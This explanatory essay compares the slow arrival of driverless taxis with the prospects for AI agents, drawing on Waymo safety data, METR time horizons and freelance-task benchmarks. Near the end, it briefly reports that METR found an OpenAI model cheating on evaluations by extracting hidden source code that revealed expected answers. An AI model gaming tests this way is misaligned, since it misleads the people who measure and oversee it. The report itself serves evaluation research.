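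It took three and a half years to get from the first public passengers to a public service without drivers. The service covered about 50 square miles of suburbs with wide streets and very little rain or snow. That was a tiny fraction of what the forecasters had promised, but these limits made the task possible.

A robotaxi company controls where its cars go, whereas a Tesla owner could switch on Autopilot on a road it was not meant for. Robotaxi passengers choose their destination, but only within the mapped area, and the company can suspend the service in a dust storm.

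Lower speeds help too. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 25 mph needs less than a third of the distance it needs at 45. A needless stop is also much less dangerous on a quiet street than on a freeway, so engineers can let the software brake even when a hazard is uncertain. When Uber tested at up to 45 mph, its software delayed hard braking to avoid false alarms. After the Tempe crash, Uber removed the delay, tested at no more than 25 mph, and reported no increase in false alarms.

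A small area also lets the company keep staff nearby to collect a car that gets stuck.

But restricting a car to a small domain is not enough by itself. Uber's car in Tempe was driving a short, mapped loop, and the company had excluded freeways, snow and heavy rain. The car could still encounter a woman crossing the road with a bicycle. Waymo tested with safety drivers in the same suburbs for years, which gave it time to find such situations before it removed the drivers.

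Waymo was careful and its competitors rushed, which partly explains why it succeeded and they failed, especially in Uber's case. But Waymo also had a rich parent company, Alphabet, that funded it through years of losses, and it had been working on the problem since 2009. It may also have been lucky. In the 2023 Cruise crash, a Nissan hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise car, and nobody knows what a Waymo car would have done in its place.

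Waymo expanded as the others withdrew. In August 2023 California allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour, but by the end of October only Waymo could still offer them. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024 and its Los Angeles service that November. It still did not take public passengers on freeways, where self-driving cars had been demonstrated in 1995.

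## Were the forecasts wrong, or only early?

People in more than a dozen American cities can now order a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat, so forecasters who promised driverless taxis by about 2020 seem to have been early. Nobody can yet buy a car that can drive itself everywhere, and it is still unclear whether the forecasters who promised one were early or wrong. Brooks also disputes that the taxis count as driverless, because they rely on people who help remotely.

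### Where driverless cars run in late 2026

Waymo leads by a wide margin in the United States. It served five cities at the end of 2025. By September 2026 it served 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it opened San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to anyone with the app (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). That month it also added nearly 250 square miles across five areas in about a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Its first public driverless service, in Phoenix in 2020, covered about a fifth of that added area.

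Waymo's cars make more than half a million trips a week. A recall in 2026 covered 3,871 of them, about twice the estimated size of the fleet in August 2025. Waymo has also begun replacing its Jaguars with a purpose-built van, the Ojai, and had about 300 in service by August, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026).

Each new city still takes preparation. Waymo said it would map the streets and test with specialist drivers at the wheel before its planned launch in Germany (AFP, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026). Denver, which Waymo opened to the public in September, gets much more snow than the cities where the company built its record, so this winter will test how well its cars handle snow.

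Tesla's service is smaller and harder to describe precisely. In November 2026 it carried passengers in five Texas cities and three in Florida. It also ran in the San Francisco Bay Area, where drivers still supervise the cars, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. Tesla gradually removed its employees from the cars elsewhere. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported only that the Austin fleet seemed to be running without them. Tesla's Model Y taxis in Dallas have run around the clock with no safety driver at the wheel since 11 November, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Tesla has also introduced the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin and Dallas.

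On 17 November, Tesla had 1,507 driverless vehicles registered in Texas, compared with Waymo's 1,321, but a registered car may not be carrying passengers. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that Texas listed 1,107 Cybercabs by the end of the month and that riders had logged 518 of them.

On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) points out that Tesla didn't explain whether these included supervised miles. They probably did, because Tesla had reported just over a million unsupervised miles in early September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*), and by mid-October its Dallas fleet, the busiest after Austin's, had driven only 608,130 miles.

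Zoox, which Amazon owns, was a distant second to Waymo at the end of 2025, and Brooks put it about two years behind. It gave free rides in vehicles without a steering wheel to people who had applied, in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. In China, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide had also put driverless taxis in several large cities by 2025.

No company sells a car that can drive its owner to any destination without someone aboard ready to take over. A Model Y can work as a taxi in Dallas with an empty driver's seat, but a Model Y owner there still has to watch the road.

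### How safe are Waymo's taxis?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have been over the same distance, or roughly 180 instead of 1,020. By the same comparison, they were in about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed somebody, while human drivers would have been in about 58.

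Waymo counts its own crashes, including those that other drivers caused, from the reports it must file with the federal government. To estimate the human crash rate, it uses police-reported crashes and total mileage from the same counties, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It divides the number of vehicles in crashes by the miles driven, because counting each collision between two human drivers only once would understate the human rate. It then gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. Finally, it raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about.

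The last two steps both affect the result. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74%. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but more than half of the crashes expected of human drivers, because Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Without San Francisco, the reduction would be about 73%, and without the correction as well, it would be about 60%. The taxis still look much safer than human drivers on the least favourable of these calculations.

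Waymo's improvement over human drivers also varied by type of crash. At junctions, human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes between vehicles, and Waymo's cars had 15. The improvement was much smaller for rear-end crashes, since even a careful car has less control over whether another vehicle hits it from behind. Human drivers would have had 169 rear-end injury crashes, and Waymo's cars had 88.

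Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of individual crashes, supports this. It describes 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, many of which involved serious mistakes by other drivers. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were nearly always being too cautious, as when one stopped on the freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The rates were 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study covered about 50 million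 miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate only in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), but Waymo did not launch its service there until 2025, so that sample was probably small.

IIHS's president, David Harkey, said that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and that the federal reporting system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

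The comparison covers only surface streets in five areas with hardly any snow. It does not adjust for the time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night. The human figure also includes people who were drunk, tired or on their phones. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. Fitzgerald (2026) thinks human driving is too low a standard, and cites an estimate that drivers are killed at ten times the rate of public transport passengers. That is a good argument for public transport, but the forecasters had promised only a car that could replace the driver.

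None of this evidence applies to Tesla. In July 2026 Tesla said its cars had driven 380,000 miles without a monitor and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). At the human injury-crash rate that Waymo uses for Austin, a car no safer than a human driver would have about a 29% chance of driving that far without one.

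### What 271 million miles can show about deaths

Waymo has now driven the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock of RAND gave as the shortest useful test of whether self-driving cars kill people no more often than human drivers do. That distance seemed absurd for a test fleet in 2016. Waymo began the second quarter of 2026 with the 220 million miles reported in its *From the road* (2026) and added about 50 million during the quarter, so it must have passed 275 million in early July.

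Driving the distance RAND calculated passes the test only if nobody died, and Waymo's published totals don't separate deaths from serious injuries. If one person had died, reaching the same confidence would take about 435 million miles. Waymo would reach that total in spring 2027 at its recent pace, and it would be enough only if nobody else died. Showing that the cars have a death rate 20% lower than human drivers would take 11 billion miles by RAND's estimate, or about 55 years at the current rate.

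RAND also used the national death rate, which includes rural highways and freeways. Waymo's taxis have mostly driven on city streets, at lower speeds, so matching the national rate would be a fairly weak achievement.

The serious-injury figures are better evidence. The cars had 3 serious-injury crashes, compared with 58 expected of human drivers. Even allowing for chance in so small a count, the cars' true rate is probably at least 85% below the human one. Deaths result from serious crashes, so it would be surprising if the cars prevented nearly all of those crashes without also preventing deaths.

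But that inference covers only the kinds of crash that have already happened. A flaw that kills several people once in a billion miles would most likely not show up in a record of 271 million miles. Quartz (2026) notes that analysts have raised the problem of catastrophic crashes, and that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo also keeps changing the software and is now changing the vehicle, so most of the 271 million miles are evidence about older versions of its system.

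### The San Francisco power cut

The crash record also misses failures in which nobody gets hurt. On 20 December 2025, a power cut began in San Francisco in the late morning and had spread across much of the city by nightfall. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars stopped at them and stayed there. By evening the cars were blocking many busy junctions.

Waymo had designed its cars to follow the local rule of treating a dark traffic light as a stop sign. Three days after the outage, the company explained that a car "may occasionally request a confirmation check" from a person before it goes. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Waymo paused the service, had the cars pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

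An example with invented numbers shows why the staff could not keep up. If 800 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each request takes a person one minute, about 13 people will be busy at any moment, so a team of 20 is enough. If a power cut makes every car ask once every five minutes, the company needs 160 people. Cars that are waiting also block other cars, which may then need help themselves.

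RAND's study treats each mile as independent in its calculations about rare events. This is reasonable when one car meets an odd situation, but a power cut puts the whole fleet in the same situation at once. A small fleet would have caused a few local hold-ups. Waymo said it had introduced its confirmation checks early on, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adjusting them to its current scale.

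To fix this, Waymo gave the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. Brooks thinks the company removed a safety feature because it had too few people to operate it. That seems a bit harsh, since thousands of successful crossings are decent evidence that the cars rarely needed the check. But Waymo is accepting a little more risk of a collision to reduce the risk of gridlock, and outsiders can't judge that trade without knowing how often the human's answer differed from the car's plan.

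Brooks's worry about earthquakes is harder to dismiss, because an earthquake could take out the mobile network and the remote staff might have to look after themselves. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other emergency workers to deal with its cars, but in a disaster they would have more urgent work.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, thirty years after Navlab 5 steered itself across the country on interstates. Waymo's cars then had trouble with road works, as Google's car had in Las Vegas in 2012.

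In May 2026, Waymo's taxis drove into freeway construction zones. The company stopped its freeway rides and filed a software recall of 3,871 vehicles, which meant updating their program while they stayed in service. It resumed freeway rides in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) describes these events.

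The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, effective 11 November, calling their freeway driving an imminent hazard to public safety. The ban also covers driverless testing and will last until Waymo gives the department enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit on US 101. It has "temporarily restricted freeway operations" in every city it serves, according to AFP's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026).

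After the fatal crash in Tempe, Uber identified specific faults and repaired them. Waymo also thought it had repaired its cars in the summer, but similar failures recurred within about four months. You would expect this if road works are many different problems that look alike to a person. The cones, signs and closed lanes in Burlingame may have had little in common with those in May.

Early demonstrations took place on freeways because fewer kinds of events happen there than on city streets. But the city service works partly because its cars can drive slowly and stop when in doubt, which they cannot do on freeways. Waymo's 82% figure does not cover freeways.

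Neither the power cut nor the freeway incidents caused a reported death, and both involved a company operating on a scale no forecaster's company had reached by 2020. These problems arose in a real service, but they show that rare situations still limit where the cars can go, even after hundreds of millions of miles.

### The case for "only early"

The optimists can fairly point out that driverless taxis now pick people up and take them across San Francisco. In November 2017, General Motors promised robotaxis in complex cities within about two years. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, more than six and a half years later. Forecasters who had this kind of service in mind were badly wrong about the timing, though less wrong than the sceptics who thought it was impossible.

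Waymo's recent expansion also favours the optimists. In January 2026 Brooks thought the company had a good chance of reaching ten cities during the year, and it reached 14 by September. It could not have expanded this fast if rare situations made each new city as hard as the first.

Calling a forecast "only early" can excuse almost any failure. Someone who promised flying cars by 2000 can still say he was early. Brooks notes that the meaning of "flying car" has also changed, from a car that could fly to an electric helicopter that provides a taxi service between fixed landing places. If those helicopters enter service, the old forecasters will no doubt claim success.

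To call a forecast early, then, we need the thing itself to have arrived, without a change of definition.

### The case for "wrong"

Brooks says companies promised a private car that would go wherever its owner told it to, with no help from anyone. No such car has arrived, and the companies have replaced that promise with an easier one.

Brooks is right about some of the forecasts. Urmson, Nissan, Baidu and, in 2015, Musk were talking about cars that people could buy. Urmson hoped his son would not need a driving licence. The son is now about 23, and he might get by without one in San Francisco but would struggle to in most of the country. Ford, Lyft and General Motors were mainly promising taxis, so Brooks can't fault them for failing to deliver a car for private buyers. Their forecasts were early, though another company eventually delivered the taxis.

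The private-car forecasts are now between five and nine years overdue. It is reasonable to call them wrong, since anyone who planned around them would have been badly misled, and no company is close to releasing a car that would fulfil them. A company might still build one, but Waymo's success is only modest evidence that this will happen soon. Waymo maps each city, tests there with drivers, and keeps people nearby to look after the cars, which is support that an owner driving to a cabin in the mountains doesn't have.

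Brooks's second objection, that the taxis are not really driverless, covers physical work as well as advice over the radio. Waymo pays gig workers around $20, through an app called Honk, for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Other people clean the cars and plug them in. A human taxi driver does all of this, and Brooks argues that robotaxis originally appealed to people because they would be radically cheaper without a driver.

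This is a good point about profits, but it doesn't show that the cars can't drive themselves. A car that needs someone to shut its door can still drive itself. Remote advice about where to go is different, because deciding what to do in a strange situation is part of driving.

### Brooks's own forecasts

In January 2018, Brooks also published dates, and they deserve the same scrutiny as the executives' dates. For most of them, he gave the earliest year in which something could happen.

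| Forecast | Not before | What has happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | None | Right |
| Driverless taxis with fixed pick-up points in a major US city | 2021 | Waymo opened in part of greater Phoenix in October 2020 | Right, or a few months out |
| Such taxis in ten major US cities, using cars that people also drive | 2025 | None | Right |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo is in 14 cities | Open, probably right |
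| A driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off, even in a limited area | 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco, June 2024 | Wrong by almost eight years |
| Driverless taxis on every street of Greenwich Village in New York and Cambridgeport in Massachusetts | 2035 | None | Open |

Brooks's record is much better than the executives', but the comparison overstates his skill. His forecast that something would not happen before 2021 could fail only if progress was fast, while an executive's forecast that it would happen by 2021 could fail only if progress was slow. Because progress was slow, almost anyone who used Brooks's format would have done well.

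Brooks's worst miss, and the one most relevant here, was his forecast that about 11 years would pass between self-driving taxis that used marked stops, like buses, and ones that would pick riders up anywhere. Waymo largely skipped the marked stops. Brooks concedes that its San Francisco service looks like what he forecast, but he does not count this as a plain miss, because people help the cars and the cars still stop in fewer places than a human driver would.

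The second reason has some merit, since he had specified arbitrary locations and Waymo rarely drops him right at his house. The first reason looks like a rule added afterwards. His forecast was about a driverless taxi service, and Waymo's staff advise the cars without driving them. He can say that he meant something stricter, but that would also allow the executives to say they meant something looser.

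Brooks also made a more recent mistake. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla's taxi without a steering wheel, the Cybercab, was years away from realistic deployment and might never happen. It began carrying passengers in Austin that September. He had been right to doubt Musk's dates for a decade, but that same doubt led him to dismiss the Cybercab too soon.

### What would settle the dispute over remote help?

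Brooks cites a general belief that the cars ask for help every few miles, and writes that Cruise admitted people intervened a few per cent of the time. Neither figure shows much about how far the cars depend on people, because a request for help might be a formality or might prevent a crash.

The most useful evidence would come from replaying Waymo's requests for help in a simulator, as Google did in 2015 with its safety drivers' takeovers. Waymo could take a large random sample and simulate what each car would have done without an answer. If the car would nearly always have made the right choice or waited somewhere harmless, the remote staff are a convenience and the service is driverless in any sense that matters. If it would often have hit something or driven into a closed road, the staff are doing part of the driving, and Brooks is right.

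The power cut was an accidental test of this kind. Many answers came late, and the cars stopped and blocked traffic. This suggests that at dark traffic lights the cars depend on people mainly to keep moving and much less to avoid collisions, but it isn't evidence about freeways.

The amount of human work matters too, and a rough calculation favours the companies. Waymo's fleet drives over 4 million miles a week. If its cars asked for help every four miles, the rate Brooks mentions, and each request took 30 seconds, the work would occupy about 210 full-time staff. Driving the same distance at an average of 15 mph would take about 6,700 full-time drivers, so remote help would require only about 3% as much labour. If each request took five minutes, though, the figure would be 31%, and the savings would be much smaller after Waymo paid for the sensors, cleaners and tow trucks.

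The trend in requests for help per mile matters more than a single average. If the cars are getting better at driving on their own, the rate should fall in Phoenix, where Waymo has operated longest. If it stays level there while the company adds cities, Waymo is expanding by hiring people to handle the rare situations that the cars cannot. California's new monthly reports will count driverless cars that get stuck on the road, but presumably not cars that request help and receive it within seconds.

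## What does the episode teach about forecasting other AI systems?

In about 2014, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy took a ride around Palo Alto in a Google self-driving car. The drive was perfect, and he thought the technology was very close. He led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, and now draws on that experience to argue that AI agents will take about a decade to work properly. An agent is a program that carries out a task of many steps by itself, such as writing and testing software. Most agents run on a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

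### The march of nines

In an October 2025 podcast interview, Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy described progress in reliability as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% has two, and so on. He said that "every single nine is the same amount of work" and that a demonstration needs only the first. His team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years.

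At that pace, each additional nine takes roughly two years. American drivers complete 99.9998% of miles without a reported crash, which is between five and six nines. A car that fails on one mile in ten would need another 8 to 12 years to match them. This is only an illustration, because Karpathy did not tie his nines to miles.

The rule is more encouraging than it sounds, because if every nine takes the same amount of work, steady work makes failures ten times rarer at regular intervals, which is exponential progress. In the toy model of rare situations, by contrast, each further nine took a hundred times as much driving as the one before. To get a date from the rule, a forecaster still needs to know how many nines a job requires and how long each one takes, and both numbers could be very different for an agent than for a car.

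### How much is software like driving?

Among other objections to the analogy, Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, said that failure does more harm on the road than in software. By his figures, a human driver makes a mistake about every seven years, and few coding agents would ever be released if they had to meet that standard. Karpathy replied that a mistake in serious software can leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. He made an exception for "vibe coding", in which someone lets an AI write a program for fun and hardly reads the result. Agents also work fast and in large numbers. If a thousand of them each made one serious mistake every seven years, together they would make one every two or three days.

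Patel also suggested that much of the decade went into teaching cars to see and giving them some common sense, abilities that today's models already have. Moving an agent into a new line of work might then be like taking a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years. Karpathy doubted that today's models already provide so much of what is needed. In the driving benchmark from Motional and the University of California, a small model trained for the job beat a much larger general one, which supports him to some extent. But Waymo has been adding cities fast, so if Patel's comparison is right, agents could spread quickly.

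He also argued that a car has to react in a fraction of a second, which limits the size of the model it can use, whereas an office worker's agent can take several minutes. His last point was that another copy of an agent costs far less than another car. Karpathy largely agreed, and said that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world".

That concession removes much of the reason to expect agents to take as long as cars did, at least for work done entirely on a computer. Karpathy still expects delays from law, insurance and public opinion. People have stopped Waymos by putting traffic cones on them, and he expects agents to face something similar.

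### Learning where mistakes are expensive

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also use self-driving cars to argue that safety can limit how fast a system learns from practice. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, which was then used to improve the cars. But this took over two decades, because safety required each round to be only a little more ambitious than the last.

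Narayanan and Kapoor call the result a "capability-reliability gap" and expect it to hold back AI agents too. Few companies would let a travel-booking agent learn by making mistakes that ruin thousands of holidays, even though those mistakes can't kill anyone.

They also describe a medical case that resembles a flattering demonstration. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

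Even a reliable system may spread slowly. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much out of electric power, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. (That figure is now more than two years old.)

Replying in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts the points about reliability and slow adoption but thinks Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact. Their argument is weaker for some kinds of work, and they mention games and translation as exceptions. Much of programming is probably another exception. An agent can run its code a thousand times on an isolated computer without hurting anybody, so it can practise more like AlphaZero than like a self-driving car.

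### A hundred steps in a row

Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and nobody corrects them, it completes n steps correctly with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps it can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

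An agent that is right 99% of the time sounds nearly finished, but it fails at most hundred-step tasks.

The assumptions that any error ruins the task and that errors are independent can both be wrong. People make many mistakes and still finish long projects because they notice most of them. If an agent learns to check its own work and repairs nine errors in ten, its effective success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, adding a nine, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Errors also may not be independent. An agent that misreads its instructions at the start may do the next 99 steps perfectly and still produce something useless.

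### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how long a task an AI agent can manage is its 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an agent's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and times them, then has each agent try every task six times. It fits a curve to the results that gives the agent's chance of success for each task length, measured by how long people take. The horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. It therefore measures task difficulty rather than how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

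A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, gives the 80% horizon as 25 minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives about half a minute. That estimate is very rough, but it suggests that an agent that can complete two-hour tasks about half the time may be dependable only on very short ones.

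METR had warned that its old tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. Its November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added much longer tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

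At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year. If every step carries the same risk, completing tasks ten times longer requires a failure rate per step ten times lower, which is one more nine of reliability. METR's graph, which optimists like to cite, therefore describes the same kind of progress as Karpathy's march of nines, which sounds like a warning. Agents have recently gained about one nine a year, while Tesla's cars gained one roughly every two years.

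The same figures give a rough idea of the delay between a demonstration and a dependable product. If the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is as wide for new models as it was for GPT-5, an agent that can do a week's work half the time would need about nine more months of progress to do it 80% of the time, and about two and a half years to do it 99% of the time. METR says the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar and expects the same at higher levels, but nobody has measured the 99% level. Two and a half years would be a serious delay for an employer who planned to lay off staff after the first demonstration, though it is much shorter than the wait for driverless cars.

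### Clean tests and everyday work

These horizons come from self-contained tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can score, mostly in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people share the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers, which is much more than a test of software tasks can show.

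OpenAI's figures from its own research staff reflect everyday work more closely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In March they had completed 23%. For tasks of four to eight hours, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents therefore completed a larger share of the longer tasks in October than of the shorter ones in March.

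The best agent succeeds about half the time on METR tasks that would take a person a week, but agents at OpenAI succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a person roughly three hours, a gap of about 13 times. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI had to estimate how long its tasks would take a person and its staff may have been using several models. But you would expect a gap of that size between a clean test and ordinary work. At METR's doubling rate, it amounts to only a little over a year of progress.

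Success rates also varied widely around the average. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, and at 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. A demonstration could therefore look impressive or discouraging depending on which kind of task it showed.

Work that needs judgment lags further behind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The usual explanation is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy when a program can check the answer and hard when it takes years to find out whether a research idea was good. Where that is true, agents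 have a problem like the one cars had, because they cannot practise easily.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 freelance projects worth a total of $144,000, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. An agent's score is the share of projects on which people judge its work to be at least as good as a paid professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Within eight months, the best score had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for its newest public model, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

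This score is a much better basis for a forecast than a demonstration, because nobody picked the projects after seeing which ones the agent could do. The score also rose faster than almost anyone would have guessed from its initial value.

The formula for long tasks helps explain the jump. Suppose each project takes 100 steps and one uncorrected error ruins it. An agent would score 2.5% if it got 3.6% of steps wrong, and 41.3% if it got 0.9% wrong. That fourfold drop in the error rate is good progress but not extraordinary, and another would raise the score to about 80%. The desert robots' sudden success in 2005 had the same explanation.

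A score of 41.3% would be hopeless for a car, but it can be useful to a client who can reject bad work. The average project on the index is worth $600. Suppose it costs $100 to have an agent try one and a person check the result, and the client hires a professional whenever the agent fails. At a success rate of 2.5%, the client saves an average of $15 per project in professional fees, for a net loss of $85. At 41.3%, the client saves $248 and comes out $148 ahead, even though the agent fails at nearly six projects in ten.

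Cars cannot work this way, because nobody can review a left turn and correct it before it takes effect. This is the most important difference between driving and most office work, but it has limits.

Trying again does not always help. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, one attempt at each task would complete 50% of the tasks. Ten attempts at each would complete only 67%, even with a perfect way to identify successful attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, ten attempts at each would complete 99.9%.

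Agents can also cheat on the tests used to evaluate them. METR (2026) reported that it detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR found that the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

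A human checker can fail too. A client who has accepted fifty good projects may not look closely at the next one, just as Google employees commuting in the company's self-driving cars stopped watching the road.

### The opposite mistake

Someone who had learned only caution from self-driving cars could easily have concluded in October 2025 that AI agents would hardly matter for years, which would have been a bad forecast. The best agent was then failing at 97.5% of freelance projects, and Karpathy, who knew the field well, said of agents as employees that "they just don't work". Thirteen months later, the best agent could do four in ten of the projects. Karpathy himself had not said that agents would hardly matter. He called the early agents extremely impressive and used them daily, and his ten-year forecast still has nine years to run.

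In 2004, the economists Levy and Murnane made a similar mistake about driving itself, which people who remember the failed forecasts for 2020 tend to forget. Sceptics at the time wrongly doubted that a computer could drive in a city, while the optimists of 2015 expected it too soon. A delay is evidence that a problem is hard, but it is weak evidence that nobody will solve it, and even weaker evidence about a different problem.

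The delay in driverless cars is a guide to another field only if that field shares its causes. Driverless cars were delayed because mistakes could kill people and couldn't be undone, practice was expensive, and the car had to deal with every situation as it came up. An AI that runs a power grid would face most of these conditions, while one that drafts contracts for a lawyer to read faces very few.

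In some fields, one success is enough. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing out a famously long argument in a form that a computer can check line by line. If the model had failed 50 times first, the computing bill would have been higher, but the proof would be just as good. In mathematics, people often want peak performance, and a forecaster would be wrong to discount it because of what happened with cars. The same is true of some dangers, because someone who wants to break into a computer network needs an agent to succeed only once.

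People can cherry-pick failures as well as successes. A screenshot of an agent making a silly mistake is as weak a piece of evidence as a film of a perfect drive, because the mistake might happen one time in five or one time in a million. Even an unbroken run of failures is weak evidence unless it is long. If METR's staff had judged 20 of the tests that models designed (an invented number) and found none useful, the true share of useful ones could still be as high as 14%, by the same reasoning that Kalra and Paddock applied to cars.

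### Six questions for a demonstration

The record of self-driving cars suggests six things to ask when a company shows what its AI can do:

1. How did the company select the example?
2. How many attempts did it take?
3. Who stood ready to help?
4. What does a failure cost?
5. How often does the system fail on cases that nobody selected?
6. How fast is that failure rate falling?

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents examples to show that the model can operate ordinary software. They include designing a circuit board, hunting for an apartment and filling in Form 1040, the main American income tax return. The tax return is a good test case because many people would like to hand it over to an AI.

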